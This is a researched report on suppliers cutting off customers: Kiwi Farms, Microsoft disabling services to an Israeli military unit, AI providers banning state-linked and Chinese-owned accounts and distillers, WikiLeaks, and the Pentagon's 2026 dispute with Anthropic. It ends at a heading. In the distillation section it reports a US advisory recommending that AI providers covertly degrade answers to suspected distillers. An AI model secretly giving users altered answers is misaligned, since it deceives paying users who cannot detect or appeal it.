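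One likely reason for the difference is that some groups still had someone to direct their audience. Thomas and Wahedi argue that removing all of a group's leaders at once leaves nobody to tell followers where to go. Kiwi Farms' operators still had a Telegram channel, where they posted 107 announcements, mostly about when and where to find the forum. A ban can also look more effective than it was if a study measures only the platform that imposed it. *Reddit Deplatforming and Toxicity Dynamics on Generalist Voat Communities* (2025) traced banned Reddit users to a smaller site, Voat, where they overwhelmed general-interest groups by sheer numbers. Voat's humour group became twice as toxic as its Reddit counterpart.

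### From forums to training runs

A forum needs little computing. Kiwi Farms' operator could reinstall ten million posts on almost any server, but he lacked protection from attacks and a connection to the internet. A large training run needs linked chips that no operator, however skilled, can improvise. The speed at which websites recovered is therefore a poor guide to how long an AI developer would be unable to train. That depends on who else has chips to rent.

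Cutting off an AI developer's chips would not necessarily work better than cutting off a website. Kiwi Farms shrank mainly because casual users did not bother to follow it, but an AI developer has paid staff and investors with strong reasons to resume from the last saved copy of its model. Its customers and engineers could also move to rival developers, much as Parler's users moved to Gab, so stopping one company might not reduce AI training overall. Cutting off access to a finished model is closer to the website cases, because a finished model is easier to replace than chips.

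Being hard to replace can also make a supplier hesitate. In May 2023 Harica, a Greek organisation that issues security certificates, gave Kiwi Farms three days to replace the certificates for its dark-web site. Harica then received threats, and one polite message pointing out that only two organisations in the world issued certificates for dark-web sites. The next day it postponed its decision, citing the forum's lack of alternatives, and waited for the police to investigate further.

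## Microsoft disables services to an Israeli military unit, 2025

In September 2025 Microsoft disabled services to a unit of the Israeli military under its standard terms of service, which ban mass surveillance of civilians. Unlike the public posts that led suppliers to drop Parler and Kiwi Farms, the unit's files were secret, and Microsoft chose not to open them.

### Intercepted calls on Azure

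On 6 August 2025 the Guardian, the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language site Local Call reported in a joint investigation that Unit 8200, the Israeli army's signals-intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls from Gaza and the West Bank on Microsoft Azure. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* is based on interviews with 11 Microsoft and Israeli intelligence sources and on leaked company documents. Azure allowed the unit to keep the calls of millions of people, while its own servers had room for those of tens of thousands of suspects. Several sources said the unit aimed to store a million calls an hour.

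According to the leaked documents, Microsoft's Dutch servers held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data in July 2025, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio. The reporters could not tell how much of it belonged to Unit 8200, because dozens of army units bought cloud services from Microsoft. Three intelligence sources said the unit had used its collection to plan airstrikes in Gaza. Several sources credited the project with preventing attacks on Israelis.

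Accounts differ on what Microsoft knew. The unit's commander met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in 2021, and Microsoft engineers then helped build a separate area of Azure for the unit. An internal document described daily contact between the two teams. Microsoft replied that Nadella had attended the meeting for ten minutes, that its work with the unit concerned cybersecurity, and that it had never been aware of any surveillance of civilians. Executives at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary knew that the unit had run out of space for audio files. One intelligence source said that nobody was supposed to tell them exactly what the files were, but thought this was easy to guess.

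### Two reviews, two answers

Microsoft had already investigated once, after the Associated Press reported in February 2025 that the Israeli military used Azure to compile intelligence from mass surveillance, including calls and text messages. Microsoft interviewed dozens of employees, examined documents and hired an outside firm to help. In May, Microsoft (2025) announced that it had found no evidence that its technology had harmed people in Gaza or that Israel's defence ministry had broken its terms. It also said it could not see what customers did on their own servers or on other companies' clouds. That does not explain why the review missed the recordings, which were reportedly on Microsoft's own servers.

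Staff and shareholders continued to press Microsoft. An engineer interrupted Nadella's speech at the company's annual conference in May, and in July 60 investors asked Microsoft to review how it monitored customers who misuse its AI tools. On 15 August, nine days after the joint investigation appeared, Microsoft announced a second review by the law firm Covington & Burling, with help from technical consultants. Microsoft said it did so because the Guardian had made "additional and precise allegations".

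On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had disabled a set of services to a unit within the ministry. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith (2025) presented this as Microsoft's own decision. He wrote that Microsoft was a company, not a government, and that like any company it decided what to offer its customers.

Microsoft had told Israeli officials the week before, according to The Times of Israel's *IDF blocked from some Microsoft services after storing surveillance data*, which cites the Guardian. Microsoft later said it had also given the ministry a chance to show that its use of the disabled services complied with the terms. Cloudflare did not mention giving the Daily Stormer such a chance when it dropped the site. But Microsoft judged the ministry's case itself and has not published the ministry's answer.

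### A finding without opening a file

Smith set two principles for the second review: Microsoft does not provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians, and it does not read customers' content in this type of investigation. The reviewers therefore did not listen to any calls. They examined Microsoft's own records, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, and found evidence that the ministry had used AI services and Azure storage in the Netherlands.

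Records like these can show how much storage a customer bought, in which country, and which AI tools it paid for, but not whether the stored audio is intercepted calls or recorded staff meetings. Emails may reveal that if the customer told somebody at Microsoft what the storage was for. AI training may leave more distinctive traces than storage does.

Microsoft relied partly on journalists for information. Smith thanked the Guardian and acknowledged that its outside sources had information Microsoft could not access because of its privacy commitments to customers. He described this limit as a promise, so it may not have been technical. A provider that broke such a promise could check more, but it would give its other customers a reason to leave.

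Smith wrote publicly that the evidence supported "elements" of the Guardian's reporting. He did not specify which elements or say outright that the files were surveillance recordings. Microsoft reportedly told Israeli officials in private that the unit had violated its terms. Unlike Parler, the Israeli army had not admitted a breach, and in August it had said that Microsoft did not work with it on storing or processing data. Microsoft's billing records made that statement hard to believe, but the evidence about the files' contents was still indirect.

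Microsoft's promise not to read customers' files may only partly explain why it knew so little. Daily Sabah's *Microsoft Israel chief to step down over military surveillance ties* reports that Microsoft also examined whether staff in Israel had fully informed its leaders about the unit's use of Azure. Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* reports that the head of Microsoft Israel left in May 2026 after an investigation into the office's work with the ministry, and that Microsoft placed the office under its French subsidiary. If staff in the Israeli office did know more, Microsoft could have learned of the project by asking them, without opening any files.

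Microsoft announced the end of the inquiry on 4 June 2026, as reported by Davies and Abraham (2026), in *Microsoft announces it will expand human rights governance and accountability measures*. It had promised to publish the factual findings, but they take up a few sentences in its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* and repeat what Smith had announced in September. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation* called it a major gap that nobody had examined the military data itself.

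The summary also lists five changes. Microsoft will review national-security deals more closely before signing them and revisit its policies when circumstances change, for example when a war begins. It will also give employees clearer guidance on acceptable use and an anonymous channel for reporting concerns, and re-examine how it manages staff who hold security clearances from foreign governments. These changes rely on closer review before a sale and reports from employees afterwards, and don't let Microsoft see more of what customers store.

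### What Microsoft switched off and what it left on

Microsoft disabled "specified" subscriptions, the accounts through which a customer buys Azure services, along with particular storage and AI services attached to them. Smith did not name the unit or the products. Associated Press' *Microsoft reduces Israel's access to cloud and AI products* (2025) reports that Microsoft declined to say whether Unit 8200 was involved. In May 2026 EFF complained that Microsoft had still not explained which services it had suspended, and the June summary did not list them either.

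The ministry remained a customer. Smith said cybersecurity work for Israel would continue, and the 2026 summary lists software, professional services, Azure cloud services and AI services, including translation, among what Microsoft still provides to the ministry. The military also controlled hundreds of other Azure subscriptions. Microsoft did not answer when the Associated Press asked how it would stop the army from moving the surveillance to one of those. As long as Microsoft does not read customers' files, it might need another leak to learn of such a move.

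### The recordings had already moved

The unit had probably removed the recordings well before Microsoft acted. According to GeekWire, the Guardian's sources said that the unit transferred them in early August, within days of the first report, and planned to put them on AWS. Neither Amazon nor the army answered the Guardian's questions about this. Microsoft's 2026 summary mentions the reports that the unit planned to move to a competitor, but nobody has publicly confirmed where the recordings ended up.

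Microsoft made its announcement seven weeks after the first report, and the unit was able to leave while Microsoft investigated. If Microsoft had suspended the storage on the day of the report, it might have cut off the unit's access to its recordings, but it would have been acting on a news story it had not checked.

An Israeli security official told the Associated Press that the cut-off did "no damage to the operational capabilities" of the army. Berger's *Microsoft’s Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech’s Intermediary Role* (2025) recounts that other military officials told Israeli media the unit had expected the move and backed up its data. Officials had reason to play down the harm, but the early transfer makes their account plausible. The cut-off may have caused harm elsewhere. In October 2026 The Yeshiva World's *EVIDENCE AT RISK* reported that the restrictions were complicating the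 US prosecution of a man accused of taking part in the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. He has asked the court to halt the authentication of six recordings that prosecutors are using as evidence.

Microsoft did stop supplying some of the services involved. There is no public evidence that the surveillance itself stopped or shrank.

### A first step or a kill switch

Amnesty International (2025) welcomed the decision as a strong signal to other technology companies, but urged Microsoft to investigate all its contracts with Israel for links to human rights violations. In October, Amnesty and other groups wrote to Microsoft, and Human Rights Watch's *Microsoft should avoid contributing to rights abuses* (2025) called the cut-off an important first step.

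Hossam Nasr helped organise No Azure for Apartheid, a campaign by Microsoft workers, and was among more than a dozen employees who lost their jobs or faced arrest after protests. He called the decision an unprecedented win, but pointed out that Microsoft had disabled only a small part of its services to a single unit.

*Microsoft's Kill Switch Over Israel's National Security*, an opinion article on the website of the Israel Democracy Institute, a think tank, treats the decision as a warning that a foreign company's compliance team could one day disable systems that soldiers need in battle or that warn civilians of air raids. It says, without giving details, that the cut-off had already affected intelligence work, which conflicts with what the officials said. It recommends that Israel build its own capacity or at least demand "ironclad contractual guarantees".

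Berger, a legal scholar at Stanford and a former clerk at Israel's Supreme Court, sees some value in a supplier's power to cut off a security agency, which alarms the think tank. Courts tend to defer to security agencies in wartime, and he doubts that the agencies' internal checks work well enough, so a supplier may be the only effective outside check. But he asks where a company would draw the line. If Microsoft objects to the surveillance itself, and not just to hosting it, the unit's use of Word or Excel might be a problem too. He also expects agencies to avoid private suppliers if cut-offs become common, and suggests that US lawmakers consider whether the government should have a say in them.

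### The Nimbus contract

Israel appears to have had guarantees of this kind from Google and Amazon since 2021, when they signed Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to supply cloud and AI services to the Israeli government, including its military, for at least seven years. In October 2025 the Guardian and its partners described the terms, using leaked Finance Ministry documents that included a final version of the contract.

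The Wire's *No restrictions and a secret wink*, a reprint of the +972 article, reports that the contract bars both companies from restricting Israel's use of their products, even if Israel breaks their terms of service or the companies change their policies. A company that cut Israel off would face a lawsuit for breach of contract and heavy financial penalties. According to a Finance Ministry analysis, Israel may use any service as it likes, provided it does not break Israeli law, infringe copyright or resell the technology. Officials wanted these terms because they feared employees, shareholders or foreign courts might push the companies to withdraw.

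The officials also wanted to be told if a foreign court ordered either company to hand over Israeli data and forbade it to disclose the order. In that case, the company must reportedly send Israel a payment that identifies the country by its dialling code, such as 1,000 shekels for the United States. The officials noted that their demands might conflict with US law.

Google declined to discuss which demands it had accepted. It said it had been clear about the terms of service and acceptable use policy that govern Nimbus, and that nothing had changed. It denied that it evades its legal obligations. Amazon said it does not discuss customers without their consent and cannot see what they run on its systems. It also denied having a process for getting around confidentiality orders. Israel's Finance Ministry said it was baseless to suggest that it makes companies break the law. It confirmed that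 both companies were under "stringent contractual obligations", but would not disclose them.

None of these replies specifically denies the ban on suspending service. Earlier reporting by The Intercept (2024) also supports the leaked documents, finding that Nimbus runs under an "adjusted" version of Google's terms of service. Google's statement would then be literally true, because a policy would still govern the contract, but not the one that applies to ordinary customers. The think tank's article assumes that Google and Amazon could cut Israel off under their usual acceptable use clauses, but the leaked terms contradict this. The contract remains confidential, and no court has ruled on whether the ban is enforceable.

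If the ban does hold, Microsoft fails Kraakman's condition about the wrongdoer's alternatives. Microsoft could refuse to store the recordings, but their reported destination was a company that had promised not to refuse. Google and Amazon reportedly won Nimbus over Microsoft partly because they accepted such terms. A provider that keeps the power to cut off a large customer may therefore lose the contract to one that gives it up. An AI developer that spends billions on compute could try to bargain for the same protection.

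## AI companies close accounts linked to foreign states and Chinese-owned firms

On 14 February 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI announced that they had closed accounts belonging to five hacking groups linked to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. AI providers have since closed many more accounts that they attribute to governments or to people working for governments. Anthropic now also refuses some customers because of who owns them, and both Anthropic and OpenAI restrict customers from using its models' answers to train competing models. All these cut-offs end access to a finished model but don't affect the user's chips.

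### Five hacking groups in 2024

Microsoft identified who was behind the accounts. Its security researchers track more than 300 groups of attackers, 160 of which they link to states, by the servers and online identities each group uses. According to Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024), the researchers began with infrastructure they already associated with the five groups. They shared what they saw there with OpenAI, which looked for abuse on its own platform. Microsoft's knowledge of a group's earlier operations, more than anything the user typed, tied an account to Russian military intelligence, for example.

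Most of the requests were routine. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024), the groups translated technical papers, looked up public information, fixed errors in code and wrote simple scripts. The Russian group researched satellite communication and radar. Some requests supported attacks more directly, such as those for drafts of phishing messages, which trick people into giving up passwords or opening harmful files. OpenAI judged that its models gave hackers little help beyond what other tools already offered. Microsoft had found no significant attack that used the models it was monitoring closely.

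A student could have asked many of the same questions without losing an account. In principles published the same day, Microsoft said it would act on any use of its AI services that it detects by a group it has identified as malicious, for example by disabling the group's accounts. Microsoft had identified the five groups as malicious because of their hacking, so it was still responding to conduct, but most of that conduct had taken place outside its AI services. Microsoft also promised to warn other AI providers when it finds such a group using their systems, and to share data so that they can check the finding and act under their own policies.

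The two companies named the groups and summarised what each had done. They did not publish how many accounts they had closed or the technical evidence linking those accounts to the groups. Neither mentioned giving account holders reasons or a way to appeal, which anyone mistaken for a foreign spy would need.

### What the later threat reports contain

OpenAI and Anthropic now regularly publish such cases in threat reports. The misuse has become more ambitious since 2024, when Microsoft thought the groups were trying out AI as another productivity tool. By March 2026, attackers were building AI into their operations from start to finish, according to Microsoft's *AI as tradecraft* (2026).

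Anthropic's September report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including hacking, surveillance, weapons and fraud. One group that Anthropic linked to Russia's foreign intelligence service used Claude in a campaign against more than 20 government, intelligence, diplomatic and defence organisations, Martin (2026) reported in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*. An operation linked to Iran used Claude to help target US naval forces, according to Basu (2026) in *Anthropic report*.

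Anthropic warns that it chose these cases because they were notable or new, and that they are not typical. Martin points out that the company did not disclose how much misuse it detects overall, so readers cannot tell what share of the problem the published cases represent. Anthropic did include technical traces that security teams can look for in their own systems. Martin notes that OpenAI's similar reporting lacks them.

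OpenAI's attributions can depend on reading what users write. In October 2026 it announced that it had banned accounts behind the Social Research Center, a supposed research body on the Indian diaspora in Latin America. OpenAI concluded that Russian operatives ran the centre through an invented person, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation in the region, as Antoniuk (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. It also found that local people did much of the centre's research, apparently without knowing they were working for a Russian operation. The operatives also used ChatGPT to write updates for their bosses. According to Huo (2026), in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*, the updates revealed more about campaigns that nobody had previously attributed to Russia. Microsoft had ruled out using this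 kind of evidence when it declined to open the Israeli unit's files.

Outsiders could check part of what OpenAI said in another case. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had banned accounts in Russia that promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described expert community based in Israel. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a website full of copied and misattributed academic work, and an index of national "sovereignty" that flattered Russia. Some researchers said the institute had falsely listed them as affiliates (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*, 2026). Their statements support the charge of deception but do not show who was behind it.

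OpenAI sometimes has a stake in the debate it is policing. In June 2026 it banned two groups of accounts that it judged likely to come from China. One had produced comments and images claiming that AI data centres were raising families' electricity bills. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* calls the debate legitimate, and many Americans with no link to China take the same side. OpenAI depends on data centres, so it benefits when people associate this criticism with a foreign government. The attribution may well be right, but independent confirmation would be more useful here than in a hacking case where victims can check the evidence against their own records.

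### Anthropic bans companies by ownership

In all these cases the provider accused the user of wrongdoing, but a rule Anthropic adopted in September 2025 requires no such accusation. Its terms already barred use from certain countries, including China, but Chinese companies kept getting access through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) extended the ban to organisations, wherever they operate, whose ownership subjects them to control from a country where Anthropic does not allow its products. This includes any entity more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in such countries.

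Suppose a Chinese company owns 60% of a Singapore firm, which owns all of a German software company. Anthropic's rule would bar both the Singapore firm and the German company, even if everyone in the German office were German. A 40% Chinese stake would not cross the majority-ownership threshold, but a minority owner with special voting rights might still count, because the test is control and majority ownership is one example of it. A company owned by a Chinese citizen living in Singapore would not automatically meet the threshold, which refers to ownership by companies.

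Anthropic mainly argues that China and similar states can legally compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, regardless of their employees' preferences. It also feared that such companies would build applications that end up serving foreign militaries, or use Claude to improve their own models and compete with American and allied technology firms. Anthropic is one of those firms, so the rule protects its business as well as national security. The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea*, citing the Financial Times, names ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba among the companies the rule could affect.

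Unlike a user banned for hacking, who can dispute the facts or stop hacking, a company banned for its ownership can only change owners, even if its record is spotless. But the ownership rule is easier to know in advance than Cloudflare's reasons for dropping the Daily Stormer were, and a company register can often show whether it applies. In Kraakman's terms, a provider that checks a register acts as a bouncer, while one that judges what thousands of conversations add up to acts more like a chaperone. The ownership rule's drawback is that honest customers lose service too. Anthropic adopted the rule as company policy, whereas the US restrictions on renting chips to Chinese companies are law.

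### Training on a rival's answers

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In its simplest form, a developer sends the stronger model many questions, keeps the best answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. AI companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, uses the term for copying a model's abilities this way without its developer's cooperation, often through covert access and in breach of the terms of use. The brief warns that the copy may lack the original's safety measures.

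OpenAI's terms restrict customers from using its models' output to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's restrict training competing systems without permission, according to a Reuters investigation carried in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). The article adds that distillation, which means training one model on another's output, is not illegal. A supplier that acts against a customer for distillation is therefore usually enforcing its own contract.

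Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic linked the activity to the developers partly through request metadata, such as where and when each request was sent.

| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Evidence that Anthropic cited |
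|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Shared payment methods, coordinated timing, and metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Metadata, infrastructure, and timing that matched its public product plans |

Anthropic also looked at patterns across accounts. One request for Claude to act as an expert data analyst looks harmless, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts suggest that somebody is collecting training data. None of the three developers had responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*.

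DeepSeek, the best known of the three, accounted for only about 1% of the exchanges. It could still have gained a lot from them, because a small set of good answers can be useful. In 2024, according to AsiaOne, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University turned about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model into 10,750 training examples in two languages, which they used to further train an Alibaba model.

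### The advisory and China's reply

The White House made a similar accusation in April 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). On 8 September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI went further and named six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) accuses the companies of extracting billions of tokens, the fragments of text that models process, from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew about the extraction, and they called distillation the core of the companies' strategy for developing AI.

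Stan (2026), in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, found the detail on each company unusually specific, but some of it is inconsistent. The agencies list Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, although Anthropic did not release it until September 2025. Their list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI released for anyone to download, so nobody needed a fraudulent account to use it. These inconsistencies do not refute the accusation. For three of the companies, it matches what Anthropic had reported in February, though the match would be weaker evidence if the agencies relied on Anthropic's data.

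The agencies recommended measures but did not order any. They want AI companies to detect suspicious accounts, share information with cloud providers and one another, and "subtly alter" their answers to suspected distillers to make them less useful for training. That last measure could be worse than a ban for a customer suspected by mistake. Unlike a banned customer, they would not know that anything had happened, so they would keep paying for the altered answers and relying on them, with no reason to appeal.

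China's commerce ministry replied the next day that the accusations were groundless and had no legal basis. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), the ministry called distillation a common and neutral technique, said that some American companies had distilled Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese firms. Chinese officials had made much the same argument in July at talks in Chengdu. A US official quoted by AsiaOne said the Chinese officials had described themselves as open to acting where distillation amounted to intellectual property theft, but had made no concrete commitment.

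The American agencies also accept that distillation is a legitimate technique. They object to companies doing it through disguised access, in breach of the suppliers' terms and regional bans. The ministry's reply, as Xinhua reported it, does not mention the accounts. The comparison with American companies is also weak where a Chinese developer has published its model under a licence that permits distillation. The ministry's complaint about suppressed competition is stronger, because the suppliers' terms do restrict customers from using what they buy to build a rival product.

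### A working Sunday in Singapore

Stricter enforcement makes mistakes more likely, although well-documented ones are hard to find. On 24 September 2026, the Chinese technology site Leiphone reported in *独家丨AWS、微软中国迎来「Claude封号潮」* that Anthropic had started a new compliance sweep the week before, and that many customers of AWS and Microsoft in Greater China had lost their Claude accounts. The article relies on unnamed insiders, and no other outlet appears to have confirmed it.

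Anthropic reportedly identified one account in Singapore because of activity on a Sunday that China had made a working day to make up for time off around the Mid-Autumn Festival. Few offices outside China would follow that calendar, so this was a reasonable clue. It suggests where the users are or whom they work with, but it is weak evidence of who owns the company, since a Singapore firm with a client in Shanghai might work the same Sunday. Leiphone did not report that Anthropic had misidentified the account.

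Leiphone's sources also said that sales staff at foreign cloud companies in China had asked people in Africa and the Americas to open accounts for Chinese customers, to get round the regional limits. If so, people working for cloud providers were helping customers evade a rule set by the company whose model they were selling. Their likely motive would be to protect sales. Some customers reportedly refused to pay for accounts they could no longer use, and Leiphone estimated that the two providers could lose hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. Kraakman's gatekeeper has to be willing to turn customers away, and salespeople with targets to meet may be unwilling to do that.

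Efforts to keep distillers out also affect other users. After the campaigns it reported in February, Anthropic tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, because people setting up fraudulent accounts exploited those routes most often. Some resellers mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers, who would also lose access when Anthropic closed the resellers' accounts.

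An ordinary user may learn that their account has been closed only when they try to log in. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Users Report Closures of Free API, Shared Team and Pro Accounts* (2026) collected unverified complaints about closures on 7 November 2026. Most of the users said they had received no email, and some said they had lost saved chats. Nothing in the complaints connects the closures with foreign states or ownership, and some of the accounts were shared, which may have broken OpenAI's terms. But the complaints illustrate how little information a wrongly suspected user might receive.

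### Evidence that outsiders cannot see

Journalists can ask the scholars listed on a fake institute's website whether they work there, and a security team can search its own records for an attacker's servers. A claim that links accounts to a named government or company is much harder to check, because it depends on private conversations, payment details and request metadata. Anthropic wrote that it had traced accounts to specific DeepSeek researchers, but it did not publish the metadata. There are decent reasons to withhold it, since publication could teach evaders what to hide and would expose the private data of anyone Anthropic had included by mistake.

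Other companies can partly check such accusations. Under Microsoft's 2024 principles, a second provider can examine the evidence before closing an account, and Anthropic said industry partners had seen some of the same distillers on their own platforms. These partners know what to look for, but they may also compete with the accused companies, as Anthropic does.

Anthropic's announcements of the ownership rule and the distillation campaigns do not describe an appeal procedure. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) make its usage policy part of the agreement with each user, so someone who thinks the company has misapplied the policy has a contractual complaint, as Parler did against AWS. A firm that Anthropic wrongly treated as Chinese-owned could produce its share register as evidence, but a user whom OpenAI mistook for a Russian operative would have to disprove a pattern that only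 OpenAI can see.

### New accounts and saved answers

Banned users often come back. Anthropic found one network of resellers that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced each one Anthropic banned. The network spread its traffic across Anthropic's service and other companies' clouds, so no single closure could stop it. The three US agencies describe systems that switch automatically to another route when a supplier blocks one. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes the return of a probably Russian influence operation, whose operators used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video models.

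Users can also spread their work across suppliers from the start. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) describes operators, apparently from China, who used or tried to use models from OpenAI and another American company, partly in connection with what looked like a surveillance operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that a Chinese influence operator also used more than one model. Such a user can continue with one model after losing access to another, unless the suppliers quickly share what they know.

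A ban also cannot take back answers that distillers have already saved. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that a team can reuse the answer to one expensive query to an American model by saving it and training on it. Chinese military researchers have also trained defence systems on outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, according to a Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents, reported in AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026).

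Bans still make evasion slower and more expensive, because evaders have to find new accounts or pay resellers, and they risk losing access in the middle of a project. But detecting a campaign early may not end it quickly. Anthropic noticed MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, and when Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, doubted that the US government's plan against distillation would worry China's AI developers.

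Observers also disagree about how much a perfectly enforced ban would achieve. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers large-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor, along with better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

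## Government pressure to drop a customer: WikiLeaks in 2010 and Anthropic in 2026

Officials who want to stop a publisher or a company can pressure the businesses it depends on. Amazon stopped hosting WikiLeaks in December 2010, a day after a senator's staff asked Amazon about it. In February 2026 the US Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, told every company that does business with the military to stop dealing with Anthropic, whose main cloud suppliers are military contractors.

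### Amazon and WikiLeaks

WikiLeaks, which publishes leaked documents, began releasing a collection of about 250,000 US diplomatic cables on 28 November 2010. When attackers flooded its site with traffic, it moved the site to rented AWS servers. On 30 November the staff of Senator Joseph Lieberman, who chaired the Senate's homeland security committee, asked Amazon about hosting WikiLeaks. The next morning Amazon told them it had stopped. Lieberman praised the decision and called on any other company hosting WikiLeaks to drop it too.

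Amazon denied that a government inquiry or the attacks had prompted its decision. It said WikiLeaks had broken two of its terms, which required customers to control the rights to their content and to make sure it injured nobody. Amazon argued that WikiLeaks did not control the rights to the classified documents and could not have redacted 250,000 of them carefully enough to protect the people named in them.

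Both reasons had weaknesses. US law gives no copyright in works of the federal government, so it is unclear whose rights WikiLeaks had infringed. The law professor Yochai Benkler pointed out in *A Free Irresponsible Press* (2011) that WikiLeaks had published only a few hundred cables by then, many of which newspapers had reviewed first. EFF criticised Amazon for giving in to a single senator. The timing supports EFF's view, although Amazon might have acted anyway. The software company Tableau was more open than Amazon, and said it had removed charts about the cables because of Lieberman's public request.

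Amazon mentioned no warning or appeal in its explanation. WikiLeaks quickly moved back to European servers, and the cables stayed online. Losing payment services hurt it more. PayPal, Visa and Mastercard stopped handling its donations within days, and WikiLeaks later said this had cost it 95% of its revenue.

### The dispute over military use of Claude

The US Department of War (the Pentagon) had used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 it asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of the model. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans.

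According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), on 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, until 5 pm on the 27th to agree. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth said, the department would label it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. The threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential.

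Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced the label and added that, effective immediately, no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". He also told Anthropic to keep serving the department for up to six months.

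A supply chain risk label lets the government keep a supplier's technology out of its systems. It usually goes to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments, according to Croxton (2026), in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*. The department relied on two laws:

- Section 3252 of the US military code lets it exclude a supplier from contracts and subcontracts for national security systems, such as those used for intelligence or for commanding troops.
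- The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 lets an agency refuse to buy from a supplier and bar its contractors from using that supplier in work for the agency.

The government later conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's much wider ban on commercial activity.

### What the order meant for Anthropic's compute

Amazon, Google and Microsoft all rent computing power to Anthropic and sell cloud services to the military. Renting out chips is a commercial activity, so on a broad, literal reading of Hegseth's order, each company had to choose between the two customers. If all three had chosen the military, Anthropic would have lost much of the compute it uses to train and run Claude, as well as the cloud marketplaces where those companies resell it. Some alternative compute suppliers, such as SpaceX, also work for the military.

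Taken literally, the order would also have caused trouble for the department, which used a version of Claude supplied through Anthropic's partner platforms. A partner that obeyed at once could not have kept that version running for six months.

On the narrow reading, Anthropic would lose military sales but keep its access to data centres. The two laws control what the government buys, directly or through its contractors. When Anthropic rents chips from Amazon, Anthropic is the buyer, and the rental puts none of Anthropic's technology into a military system.

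Government lawyers took the narrow reading in court. According to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, they said contractors could still use Claude for work outside the department, and could even use it under a general licence to write software for a national security system. But Hegseth never withdrew his order, and at a hearing in March the government refused to agree to an injunction against it.

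The three cloud providers chose the narrow reading. In early March, Microsoft said its lawyers had concluded it could keep offering Claude to customers other than the department. Google and Amazon also said Claude would stay available for work outside defence. Microsoft filed a court brief in support of Anthropic. None of the three is known to have cut Anthropic's compute.

The providers still took a risk, because the department has wide freedom to choose its contractors and could have quietly punished a company by awarding its next contract to another. But they had more reason to resist than Amazon had in 2010, since Anthropic was a very large customer and Amazon and Google had invested in it.

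Other businesses were more nervous, and more than a hundred corporate customers told Anthropic they had doubts about dealing with it. One partner replaced Claude with a rival model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration, which has no military role. Anthropic estimated that the full measures would cut its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars.

### Judge Lin finds retaliation

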